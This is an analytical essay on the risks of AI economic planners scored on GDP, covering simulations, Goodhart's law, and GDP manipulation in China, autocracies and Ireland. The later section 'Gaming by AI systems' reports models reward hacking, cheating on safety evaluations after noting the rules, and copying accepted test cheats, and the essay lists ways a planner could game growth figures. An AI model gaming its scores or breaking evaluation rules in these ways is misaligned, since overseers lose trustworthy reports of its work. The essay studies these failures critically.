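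Seventeen models were more accurate when the published finding favoured intervention. Average accuracy was 70 percent on those findings and 60 percent on findings that favoured markets. The gap was 20 percentage points in healthcare but only 1 point in trade. Some of the overall gap may come from models guessing the more common answer. Among findings that supported one side or the other, 58 percent supported intervention, as did about 60 percent of the models' predictions.

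Newer models may not share this lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate on findings that favoured markets.

Lee and colleagues also found that in two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the lean was present before the training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, and grew during that stage. This suggests that models can pick up economic leanings from the text they learn from, which supports part of O'Neill and colleagues' argument. But this lean was towards government intervention, which is different from favouring growth.

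### How instructions and tools override a default

A model's default leanings matter only where its instructions leave room for them. Kunkel and colleagues gave three models a role in the prompt. The models tended to give less green answers as an economically liberal politician, and gave greener ones as an employee of a campaigning charity. Across six such roles, answers shifted by an average of 1.3 to 2 points on scales from 0 to 10. They shifted by 0.7 to 1.9 points when the prompt assigned the role to the user instead. A planner might therefore give different advice just because its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any question, mentions it works for a finance ministry.

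A ministry can also state the goal outright, as Mi and colleagues did when they told a language model to pursue GDP. The model's default weight on growth then no longer mattered much.

Further training can change a model's default preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied attitudes to risk by having twelve models choose between investments. All twelve were cautious, to different degrees. The strength of their preferences changed when the researchers reordered the options or added one that was plainly worse than another. The researchers also trained an open model towards several chosen levels of caution, and its choices closely matched each level. If weights on growth behave in the same way, the precise figures from any one experiment depend partly on how the options were presented, and a ministry could train a model to give growth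 whatever weight it wanted.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that fairly cheap training on politically skewed text can make a model left-leaning, moderate or right-leaning.

A forecasting tool can have a similar effect even if nobody mentions growth as a goal. Suppose a model has the weights from Chupilkin's original experiment, with 3 points for growth and 16 for unemployment, and has to choose between two pension reforms. Its only forecasting tool reports slightly higher GDP under one reform, and it has no figures for unemployment, inequality or emissions. The model might request or estimate the missing figures, but if it relies on the tool alone, it can apply only the growth weight and will choose the reform with higher GDP, as a growth maximiser would.

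### Whose preferences are these?

A model's priorities may have no more public endorsement than a growth target, although critics of growth might welcome a model that gives more weight to jobs and pollution. No Spanish or German voter approved the budgets that the four models drew up. GPT-4o and DeepSeek gave the two countries almost identical budgets, although the prompts described different problems. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models follow public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions.

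Real budgets are also an imperfect record of what people want, because they contain decades of old promises. Some younger Spaniards might well prefer the models' version. But unlike a model, a government that cuts pensions has to defend the decision and can lose office over it. An identifiable person or institution is also responsible for a growth target, whereas it is possible that nobody chose a preference that emerged in training.

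*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. People may still absorb the bias. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments in which people changed how they divided a government budget after talking to a politically slanted model, moving towards the model's position even when it conflicted with their original views. If a government surveyed people who had already consulted its AI planner, their approval would partly reflect the planner's influence.

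## What a planner does when told to maximise GDP

A planner that maximises GDP can make people worse off even if it obeys every law, doesn't manipulate the statistics and delivers the growth its designers asked for. The harm comes from what GDP leaves out, and free time is the easiest of these omissions to quantify.

### Sixteen waking hours

Suppose a woman has 16 waking hours a day and works h of them. Each hour of work produces one unit of output, which she consumes. She values both consumption and free time, and the more she has of either, the less an extra unit adds. Economists often write such preferences with natural logarithms:

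utility = ln(h) + ln(16 − h)

If the worker goes from 4 hours of work to 8, her output doubles and her utility rises from 3.87 to its maximum of 4.16. At 12 hours she produces three times as much as she did at 4, but her utility is back to 3.87, and at 14 hours it drops to 3.33. A planner scored on output would keep her working past the eighth hour.

The woman would choose to work 8 hours a day, so the planner needs a way to make her work more. It could use a poll tax, which takes the same amount however much she earns. Suppose the government takes 4 units a day from her and spends them on something that does her no good. She now works 10 hours because she is poorer. GDP rises by a quarter, from 8 to 10, since it includes what the government buys. But she has only 6 units to live on and 6 hours to herself, and her utility falls to 3.58.

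### The Economic World Model experiments

*Economic World Model* comes closest to testing a growth-maximising planner, using a simulated US economy. Mi and colleagues trained the simulated households on a survey that interviews the same families several times, to capture how a family's spending and working hours change with its circumstances.

The planner was DeepSeek Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It set policy either with or without guidance from trial runs in the simulator. Both versions had the same goal, but one was a stronger optimiser, so comparing them is a fair way to find out what happens as a planner gets better at raising GDP.

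In the tax experiments, the planner controlled how high taxes were and how steeply they rose with income. The simulator uses equations from EconGym, where Mi and colleagues define a household's income after tax as

(1 − τ) · i^(1−ξ) / (1 − ξ)

Here i is income before tax, τ sets the level of tax and ξ sets its progressivity. When ξ is zero, everyone pays the same rate τ. When ξ is 0.2, a worker who doubles her income before tax takes home 74 percent more, and people on very low incomes receive money instead of paying tax. In the pension experiments, the planner set the retirement age and the contribution rate.

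When the goal was GDP, the guided planner set lower and flatter taxes than the unguided planner. These taxes raised take-home pay above the level under the unguided planner from 2015, working hours from 2016 and consumption from 2017. By 2025 people were working 13.29 percent more hours and GDP was 8.89 percent higher, so output per hour was about 4 percent lower. The simulator's production equation would give roughly the same drop if people worked longer with the same machines and technology, so the extra GDP seems to have come almost entirely from extra work.

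Mi and colleagues also ran a version with an epidemic in 2020, and the pattern was stronger. By 2025, hours were 15.28 percent higher and GDP was 10.29 percent higher than under the unguided planner.

The table adds the results for the other goals, all without an epidemic. Every figure compares the guided planner with an unguided one that had the same goal.

| Goal | What the guided planner did | Hours worked | GDP | Other result |
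|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, through taxes | Lower, less progressive income tax | +13.29% | +8.89% | Higher consumption |
| GDP, through pensions | Later retirement, mostly lower contributions | +3.10% | +2.05% | Slightly higher consumption |
| Welfare, through taxes | Higher, more progressive income tax | −12.39% | −11.11% | Welfare +34.40% |
| Pension savings, through pensions | Contributions of 17.5% of pay instead of 9.4% | −3.41% | −2.47% | Fund balance +87.11% |

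*Economic World Model* gives a formula for the utility of a single household, and EconGym defines welfare as the total over all households:

welfare = Σ [ cᵢ^(1−σ) / (1−σ) − hᵢ^(1+γ) / (1+γ) ]

Here c is a household's consumption and h is its hours of work. A higher σ means that extra consumption loses its value faster, and a higher γ means that extra work becomes a burden faster. If σ were 2, raising one family's consumption from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars would add more welfare than raising another's from 20,000 to a million. A planner with this goal has two reasons to tax steeply. It can move money to poorer families, and its goal counts a reduction in working hours as a gain.

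### Reading the results

"Lower taxes" means lower than the unguided planner chose, which could still be higher than real American taxes. The unguided planners in the GDP and welfare experiments also set their own policies, so their economies may have differed. The 8.89 and 11.11 percent figures therefore can't be combined to conclude that the choice of goal changes GDP by 20 percent.

Mi and colleagues also do not report what happened to welfare when the planner maximised GDP. People worked more, which lowers welfare, but also consumed more, which raises it, and the net effect depends on σ and γ. The evidence of harm is indirect, because it comes from a planner that was told to raise welfare and did the reverse of what the GDP planner did. EconGym offers a more direct comparison, because later retirement raised GDP and lowered welfare in the same simulated population.

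Utility has no natural zero, so the welfare gain of 34.40 percent doesn't mean that people were a third better off. For the woman with 16 hours, going from 4 hours of work to 8 raises utility by 7 percent. Adding 10 to every utility figure changes none of her choices but reduces the same improvement to 2 percent.

A bigger worry is that the results depend on how people's working hours respond to taxes, and changes in hours are what the simulator predicts worst. On a scale where 1 is no better than guessing the average change for everyone, its error for individual changes in hours was 0.94. It also has too few people without jobs, with 7 percent working no hours compared with about 24 percent in the survey data. Its totals are much more accurate, and its one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were all within 0.8 percent of the real figures. But a model can forecast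 an ordinary year well and still be wrong about what people would do under taxes they have never faced.

The simulated families also copy past behaviour instead of choosing what is best for them. A real family could decline extra hours that it found not worth the money. Mi and colleagues appear to have used the same simulator both to advise the planner and to measure its success, so some of the gains may come from quirks of the simulator that the planner learned to use. The direction of the results is believable, since most economists would expect lower marginal tax rates to encourage work, but the sizes deserve much less trust.

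### When an objective leaves something out

GDP leaves out more than free time, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical argument that such omissions are dangerous in general. The paper models a world with L attributes that people care about, such as goods, free time and clean air. People's utility U rises with each of them, but resources are limited, so nobody can have unlimited amounts of everything. A designer gives an AI an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps changing the world to score higher.

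The first result is that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if any free time were left, for example, the AI could convert a little of it into goods and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest possible level might be bearable. The main theorem adds two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u.) Diminishing returns guarantee this under some technical assumptions. The second is that an unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, an AI that keeps maximising the same incomplete objective will eventually push people's utility below any given level, whichever attributes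 the designer picked and however the AI optimises.

The woman with 16 hours meets both conditions, since her utility falls without limit as her free time approaches zero. A law could stop the second condition from holding. If it guaranteed her 6 hours of free time, a planner could make her work at most 10 hours, which would give her a utility of 4.09. That is slightly below her best but above the 3.87 she had when she worked 4 hours. A guarantee of only 2 hours would leave her with a utility of 3.33.

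Defenders of growth can reasonably reply that the theorem holds resources and technology fixed, while much of the case for growth is that it loosens those limits. Suppose technology improved until each hour of work produced three units instead of one. The woman would then be better off working 14 hours, with utility of 4.43, than she was working 8 hours with the old technology. Working 8 hours with the new technology would raise her utility further, to 5.26, so a planner that kept her at work for 14 would waste much of the gain.

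In EconGym's equations, productivity drifts at random and no policy affects it. A planner can therefore raise GDP by getting people to work or save more, but not by encouraging invention. Simulators built this way may make growth maximisation look worse than it would be in a real economy, where a planner might fund research instead.

The theorem also applies to the welfare planner, whose formula covers consumption and hours but omits everything else, including clean air and safety. The formula omits less than GDP does, but a strong enough optimiser could still sacrifice whatever it leaves out.

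How much of this applies to real systems is debatable. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Its meta-review, which summarises the reviewers' opinions, was favourable but raised a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. The word "eventually" in the theorem also makes it hard to use in practice, because it gives no date and could mean next year or never.

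### When a proxy stays harmless

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether a flawed measure is good enough depends on how often it is wildly wrong. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign form and dropped the earlier assumption that a measure's errors are independent of the goal.

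To apply their set-up to a planner, imagine a huge list of possible policies. Each has some effect G on welfare and some effect M on GDP, and the difference between them is the discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

The planner considers only policies with M above some very high threshold m. The question is how high G is, on average, among those policies.

If G and ξ both follow the bell curve, extreme values are very rare, as with human height. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average G among the chosen policies is then approximately

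(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ, and c is their covariance. Suppose a is 4, b is 1 and c is zero. Welfare then rises by about 0.8 for every point the planner adds to the bar. This is the benign case. Among the very best policies for GDP, a slightly higher GDP says almost nothing about which is better for people, but all of them are good.

Welfare is sure to rise with GDP on average if it varies more across policies than the discrepancy between the two does. Otherwise, welfare can fall as GDP rises. For example, if welfare has a variance of 1, the discrepancy has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, welfare falls by an average of 0.25 for every point of GDP the planner adds. The negative covariance means that GDP tends to overstate welfare most where welfare is low. Overwork fits this pattern, and so would a policy that raises GDP by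 damaging people's health.

The outcome is worse when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values occasionally occur, as they do with personal wealth. A policy that clears a very high bar then probably does so because of an extremely large discrepancy, not because it is good for anyone. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large discrepancies go with low welfare, and the average welfare G among the chosen policies shrinks towards zero, its lowest possible value. In one version of the example, making the bar ten times as high reduces average welfare to a hundredth of what it was.

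No published source establishes which of these cases describes economic policy, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave measuring such tails in real applications to future work. My guess is that the tail depends on the planner's powers. A planner that can rewrite labour law, sell public land and set the school-leaving age has many more ways to produce a freak result than one that can only move income tax by two points.

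### A general limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. They argue that some discrepancy is certain, because no developer can write human preferences down completely and training never produces a system that fully satisfies even the objective the developer did write. Because nobody can describe the true goal mathematically, nobody can know in advance how heavy the discrepancy's tail is, or when more optimisation starts to do harm. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent.

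The claim that the breaking point can't be found in advance fits GDP well. In the 16-hour example the breaking point is the eighth hour, and a planner that has only output figures can't detect it. Maier and colleagues go further and call the strong, harmful form of Goodhart's law a "plausible default", because a discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions that the objective leaves open. That is an argument from plausibility, and they acknowledge that the underlying results are proven only for specific families of distributions. It is also unclear where to put a limit when the breaking point is unknown, and a cautious guess could stop a poor country's planner when people were still working 4 hours and wanted more.

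They mainly fear a system that resists correction, so that even one serious mistake could not be undone. A tax planner that advises a minister is different, because people can notice that they are tired and the ministry can change course.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the case for limits more precisely. They study objectives that, like a GDP reward, score outcomes regardless of how the AI brought them about. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best an AI could do while knowing nothing about the world or what people want. The lower one is the result of an AI skilfully pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want. Under their conditions, a capable enough AI produces a catastrophic result unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information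 about people's preferences, and GDP growth, as a single number, provides little of that information.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. Likewise, in the 16-hour example, a planner that could raise the woman's working day from 4 hours to 8, but no further, would only benefit her.

A planner whose tax rates take effect automatically can do damage without any skill, so one of their assumptions fits it badly. They assume that random or simple behaviour is safe because serious damage takes skill, and give the example of a robot with an untrained neural network, which would just fall over and lie there. When Mi and colleagues put a language model in charge of taxes, pensions and the central bank in EconGym, the simulated economy lasted 7 years. It lasted 2 years with one type of reinforcement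 learning in all three roles, and between 69 and 78 years with only real-world policies. To make an economic planner safe, a ministry would therefore need to limit what it controls as well as how capable it is.

### Voters, courts and households

An obvious objection is that no real planner works alone. Workers can refuse overtime, voters can remove a government and courts can strike down its policies. The OECD's examples of AI in finance ministries support this objection, since officials still make the decisions in all of them. For a planner with more authority, the objection would hold only under fairly demanding conditions.

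In some cases, households are the strongest check on the planner. If there were many people like the woman with 16 hours in the earlier example, and the government taxed their income at 50 percent and returned the money in equal shares, each would work about 5.3 hours, which is less than is best for them. A planner told to maximise GDP would cut the tax to zero. Everyone would then choose to work 8 hours, the best outcome for them, so maximising GDP does no harm in this case.

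That good result depends on two conditions. First, people have to be alike, because otherwise cutting the tax also takes money from those who depend on the revenue. Second, the planner's policies have to let workers choose their own hours. The poll tax failed the second condition because it changed what the woman could afford. A later retirement age has a similar effect on anyone who can't afford to stop work without a pension.

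Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer voters a useful model of what a check on an AI requires. In a second version of their set-up, a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the AI's objective, replaces it or switches the AI off. In the worst case this isn't enough, because the AI could destroy a great deal of something its objective doesn't mention for a tiny gain in its score before the next inspection. The only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. The check starts to work if the AI is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices unmentioned things only where doing so produces a real gain in the objective. A person who picks the attributes that matter most at the moment can then be sure that small enough improvements in them will raise utility.

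When the woman works 4 hours, an extra unit of output is worth three times as much to her as an extra hour of free time, so GDP is the right target. At 8 hours the two are worth the same, and past that point free time is worth more. A government that watched closely for that point could tell its planner to pursue growth while the country was poor and give it a different goal later.

Voters would need to know about more than GDP to do this. They know their own working hours, but few can see a falling water table or a pension fund that will run out of money in thirty years. Officials would also have to report the figures honestly, and elections would have to come often enough for voters to respond while the harm was still small. But in the simulation by Mi and colleagues, lower taxes raised take-home pay a year before hours went up. Voters in an election held during that year would have had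 the extra money but not yet the longer hours, and might well have re-elected the government that brought in the planner.

Courts work more like the guarantee of 6 hours of free time. They can enforce a maximum working week, a minimum pension or a limit on pollution, whatever the planner's objective. But a court can only protect what the law already covers, so each thing that GDP omits would need its own legal minimum, set high enough to matter. The planner must also have no say over those minimums. A planner that recommends labour law as well as taxes could advise parliament to relax the limit on working hours, and accurately forecast that GDP would rise as a result.

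## How growth figures are gamed

In the simulations, the planner that maximised GDP at least produced more output. A growth target can also fail when reported GDP rises but the economy barely changes. A small example is paying two neighbours to mind each other's children instead of their own. Officials with output and growth targets have found ways to inflate the figures on a much larger scale, and an AI planner could use most of the same methods.

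### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure M can stop tracking the goal G.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when measured growth is true growth plus a random error. Suppose true growth averages 5 percent across a country's provinces, and the errors in the statistics vary as much as true growth does. Provinces that report 9 percent will have true growth of about 7 percent on average, because selecting high figures also selects upward errors. Likewise, a planner that tries a thousand tax schedules in a noisy simulator and picks the one with the highest simulated growth will get less growth than the simulation predicted.

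Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat. These views are compatible because a planner can use Bayes' rule to lower its forecast from 9 percent to 7, but it can't remove the error. Ordinary noise like this falls under Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, so it does fairly little harm.

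Extremal Goodhart occurs when a planner pushes a measure far outside the range anyone has observed. Suppose a country has always invested 20 to 30 percent of its GDP, and living standards rose faster in years of high investment. A planner that learned this pattern might push investment to 60 percent. Earlier investment built roads that connected towns to markets, but the additional investment would build roads alongside ones that were already half empty.

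In causal Goodhart, the planner's action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. GDP and household incomes usually rise together because higher productivity raises both. A government that borrows to build an airport nobody needs raises GDP without raising productivity, so the usual gain in incomes doesn't follow. This can happen even with one small airport, whereas extremal Goodhart happens only at extreme values. In the crudest version of causal Goodhart, the planner sets the number directly, like a teacher who changes a pupil's grade.

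In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the (possibly legendary) example of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Under a growth target, a mayor who wants promotion might report output from factories that don't exist. An AI planner could be misled by such figures, or it could mislead the ministry that scores it.

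### Output targets before GDP

Soviet planners judged factories largely by gross output, the full value of their products, including the materials they had bought. A factory that turned 60 roubles of cloth into a 100-rouble coat could switch to cloth that cost 100 roubles and make a coat valued at 140, raising its gross output by 40 percent without doing any more work. GDP can't be inflated this way because it counts only the value added, which is 40 roubles for either coat.

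No definition of growth prevents false reporting. *Mayors' Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China* (Zeng and Zhou, 2023) cites research on the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1961, when ambitious officials exaggerated food production, which resulted in a huge number of deaths.

### Chinese growth targets

Chinese officials have had strong personal reasons to report high growth. Li and Zhou (2005) found in *Political turnover and economic performance* that provincial leaders with better economic results between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) report in *Taming Cycles* that provinces set higher targets than the national government, and cities set higher ones still. Local governments raise their targets quickly in a boom but lower them slowly in a slowdown.

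In *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018) looked for signs of manipulation by subtracting each local government's growth target from the growth it reported. Narrow successes were about four times as common as narrow misses among provinces, and five times as common among prefectures, the level of government below them. If nobody managed the figures, the two should be about equally common.

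Kefan Chen, using targets for more than 300 cities, found 50 to 100 percent more results at the threshold than expected. This is compatible with the finding of five narrow successes for every narrow miss. If 100 cities were expected to narrowly miss their targets and 100 to narrowly meet them, moving 67 of the misses over the line would leave 33 misses and 167 successes. The ratio would then be about five to one, with 67 percent more successes than expected.

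Growth figures can pile up just above the target even if nobody lied. A mayor who sees in October that growth is running low can invent output or raise it by ordering a new road. In an early draft, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2014) call these "paper" and "real" management, and find strong evidence of the first and some evidence of the second.

Zeng and Zhou used an age limit on promotion to separate real growth from inflated figures. Chinese mayors could win promotion until the age of 57, but not from 58. Mayors on either side of the cutoff should otherwise be similar, so a sudden drop in reported growth at 58 would suggest that ambition had been raising the figures. Between 2003 and 2013, the chance of promotion added 3.4 percentage points to reported growth, when the average city reported about 11 percent. It added almost nothing to night-time light seen from space, electricity use or the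 number of new firms. The effect disappeared after 2013, when the Communist Party gave GDP less weight in promotions.

Zeng and Zhou also checked whether ambitious mayors were spending more on things that satellites would miss, and found no increase in government expenditure. This check is limited because local governments did much of their borrowing outside their regular budgets, as Chang and colleagues show. Still, some provincial leaders later confessed, including the governor of Liaoning, who admitted in 2017 that the province had falsified its GDP and fiscal revenue by at least 20 percent between 2011 and 2014.

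China's National Bureau of Statistics calculates national GDP separately, so false local figures don't necessarily make the national figure false. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen et al., 2019) found that from the mid-2000s the provinces' GDP figures added up to about 5 percent more than the national total. The bureau was evidently correcting for exaggeration, but that leaves open whether it corrected enough.

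Chen and colleagues compared official output with receipts from value-added tax, which firms have little reason to pay on sales they never made. The two matched fairly well until 2007 or 2008. After that, local exaggeration got worse, but the statistics bureau's correction for it didn't grow. They estimate that growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official rate, which would have left the economy about a tenth smaller by 2016. A separate method, based on indicators such as night lights, electricity and rail freight, also suggested that the correction was too small.

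Economists disagree about China's figures. The draft by Lv and colleagues cites earlier studies that found official growth broadly plausible and others that found it overstated. The 1.8-point estimate also depends on a stable link between tax receipts and output, which could have changed if officials collected the tax more or less strictly.

### Real spending that stops meaning much

Local governments can game growth targets by investing and borrowing more, as well as by falsifying data. Chang and colleagues studied how these governments responded when growth fell short. When a province missed its target by one percentage point, infrastructure investment rose by about 0.4 percent of GDP. After 2010, a similar miss by a city was associated with extra local government debt worth 0.76 percent of GDP. They estimate that such shortfalls added debt worth 14 percent of GDP between 2011 and 2019.

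This spending paid for real workers and concrete, so it properly counted as GDP, but GDP became a much worse guide to the rest of the economy. From 2002 to 2008, when growth easily beat the national target, an extra percentage point of provincial GDP growth was associated with 0.9 points of extra growth in retail sales. From 2011 to 2019, when growth stayed close to the target, it was associated with only 0.06 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The link between GDP growth and the revenues of listed companies also disappeared.

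Part of this may be causal Goodhart, because governments propped up GDP by borrowing, and part may be extremal Goodhart, because the best sites for roads and railways ran out. Chang and colleagues can't fully separate the two, and the 2008 financial crisis changed much else in China's economy. An AI planner with a growth target and the power to borrow could produce the same pattern without falsifying any data.

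### Night lights and dictators

Other countries exaggerate their growth too. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP with brightness at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Richer places are generally brighter, and governments find it hard to fake satellite measurements of light. Martinez asked how much reported GDP growth accompanies a given increase in light, and whether the answer depends on the type of government.

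The same increase in night-time light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 percent, so they would report true growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent. The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many differences in economic structure and development that might lead autocracies to use less light per unit of output. It was wider in years of low growth and before elections, when, according to Martinez's 2018 draft, governments had more reason to exaggerate.

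Autocrats seem to be selective about which figures they falsify. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez explains that they leave trade figures alone because other countries record the same shipments. They mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which no outsider can verify.

### Ireland's 26 percent

Ireland reported GDP growth of 26.3 percent for 2015, though it had no such growth target and falsified nothing. According to the Central Statistics Office's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016), household consumption rose by 4.5 percent that year and employment by 2.6 percent. The office defended the GDP figure as an accurate application of international rules.

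Multinational companies had moved assets to Ireland, mostly intellectual property such as patents. Income from those patents then counted towards Irish output, even if the factories using them were abroad. Irish statisticians explained the effect in a paper for a United Nations expert group, *De-globalized GDP by using modified GNI* (2017). Gross national income (GNI), which measures what residents earn, rose by 34.4 percent in current prices. With depreciation (the loss in value of assets as they age) subtracted, it rose by only 6.3 percent.

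The statistics office began publishing a modified measure, GNI\*, in July 2017. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2017) gives the formula:

GNI\* = GNI − retained earnings of relocated companies − depreciation of foreign-owned domestic capital

The relocated companies are firms that have moved their headquarters to Ireland but whose owners are mostly elsewhere. The depreciation is mainly on intellectual property and on aircraft that Irish companies lease to foreign airlines.

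The gap between the two measures is still large. In 2025 Irish GDP was 602.4 billion euros and GNI\* was 334.0 billion, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026). GDP grew by 8.0 percent that year and GNI\* by 4.7 percent.

A planner scored on Irish GDP would have learned from 2015 that attracting a few companies' patents raises its score more than years of work on schools or housing. It could have pursued those patents without intending to deceive anyone. Statisticians corrected this particular problem with GNI\*, but only because they noticed an absurd number. If the patents had arrived gradually and added one percentage point a year, the growth might have been mistaken for the result of good management.

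### Gaming by AI systems

AI systems were gaming their scores long before anyone proposed using one to set taxes. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles hitting them. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but the system outscored human players by about 20 percent on average.

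Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, linked such failures to the law's four variants. The CoastRunners system needed no information about the people who wrote its score. Deliberate manipulation by an AI still seemed some way off in 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described the models in its experiments as too weak for adversarial strategies, but suggested that later systems might be capable of them.

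Current models do knowingly break test rules. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of an evaluation or did something the rules explicitly banned. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about banned actions in cybersecurity tests, then took those actions anyway. AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

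*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating starts and spreads among agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

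Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to that one sentence in the instructions. When single agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't receive it and had no earlier work to look at.

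Once agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the system had accepted a cheat, but when it came afterwards, 82 percent of agents still cheated.

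The behavior varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

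The faulty test has a close parallel in economic planning. If a ministry sets a growth target of 6 percent in an economy that can manage only 4, no honest policy can meet the target, so the planner has to report failure or find another way to reach 6. A ministry could also unwittingly repeat Vaid's acceptance sentence by announcing that it will approve any plan forecast to meet the target. If regional planners could read one another's approved plans, they might then copy an accounting trick, much as the agents copied code.

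But none of these tests gave an agent an economy to run, so we can't infer from their rates how often an AI planner would game GDP. A programming test returns its result in seconds, and the agent can try again. GDP figures take months, statistical offices revise them, and people outside the planner's control compile them. Those delays make gaming harder to learn by trial and error. Gaming is also harder to detect with GDP, because nobody has a correct answer to compare with the published figure. Vaid planted the opening cheat in most of the experiments, and nobody knows how often agents at work make one unprompted.

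### Moves open to an AI planner

Any planner scored on GDP would have several ways to raise the figure without much benefit to anyone, and most of them are legal. Ministries can make each one harder, but they probably can't rule all of them out. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) argues that some distortion is unavoidable whenever people use metrics to motivate behaviour.

**Moving unpaid care into paid markets.** Suppose a planner subsidises nurseries, and a parent who was looking after a toddler takes a job that adds 30,000 dollars to output. The nursery adds another 12,000. GDP rises by 42,000 dollars, but 12,000 of that replaces care the child was already getting. The policy may still be good, particularly if the parent wanted the job. But the planner's score overstates its benefit, and the planner would favour it even for parents who wanted to stay at home.

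Statisticians can correct for this with a supplementary account that puts a value on unpaid work. If they value the parent's care at 12,000 dollars, the planner gets no credit for moving that care to a nursery. But any such value is an uncertain estimate, as Kuznets knew. If statisticians chose 8,000 dollars, the planner would still get credit for 4,000 dollars for each child it moved.

A planner scored only on this year's growth could raise its score by **pulling spending forward**. For example, it could announce in autumn that the tax on new cars will go up in January, so that people buy in December. If the economy produces 100 units a year and the planner shifts 2 units from next year into this one, growth is 2 percent this year and about −4 percent next year, while output over the two years is still 200 units.

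Something similar happened in Ireland in 2025, though no planner arranged it. The Irish Times' *Economy grows by almost 13% in GDP terms last year* (2026) reported that "front-loading", in which activity happens earlier than it otherwise would, had boosted GDP and that growth would slow as the effect faded. GDP then fell by 7 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

The obvious safeguard against gaming is to score several years together and wait for the final figures. In March 2026 Ireland's Central Statistics Office put growth for 2025 at 12.3 percent, and by July it had cut the figure to 8.0 percent. A planner rewarded on the March estimate would have kept credit for more than four percentage points of growth that the revision removed. But a planner that learns from its results would learn very slowly if it had to wait for final figures. Debt can also postpone the cost of growth until after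 any scoring period ends. And if the planner discounts the future by 5 percent a year, it counts a loss twenty years away at only about a third of its real size.

**Favouring what is easy to count.** A planner that needs visible results by the end of the year will tend to choose a new bridge, which has a contract, a price and a completion date, over better advice from family doctors, because the illnesses that advice may prevent don't appear in GDP. It could also expand free public services, which statisticians often value at what they cost to provide. Hiring a thousand clerks with nothing to do would then add their full pay to GDP. Martinez found that dictators exaggerated this same part of the accounts.

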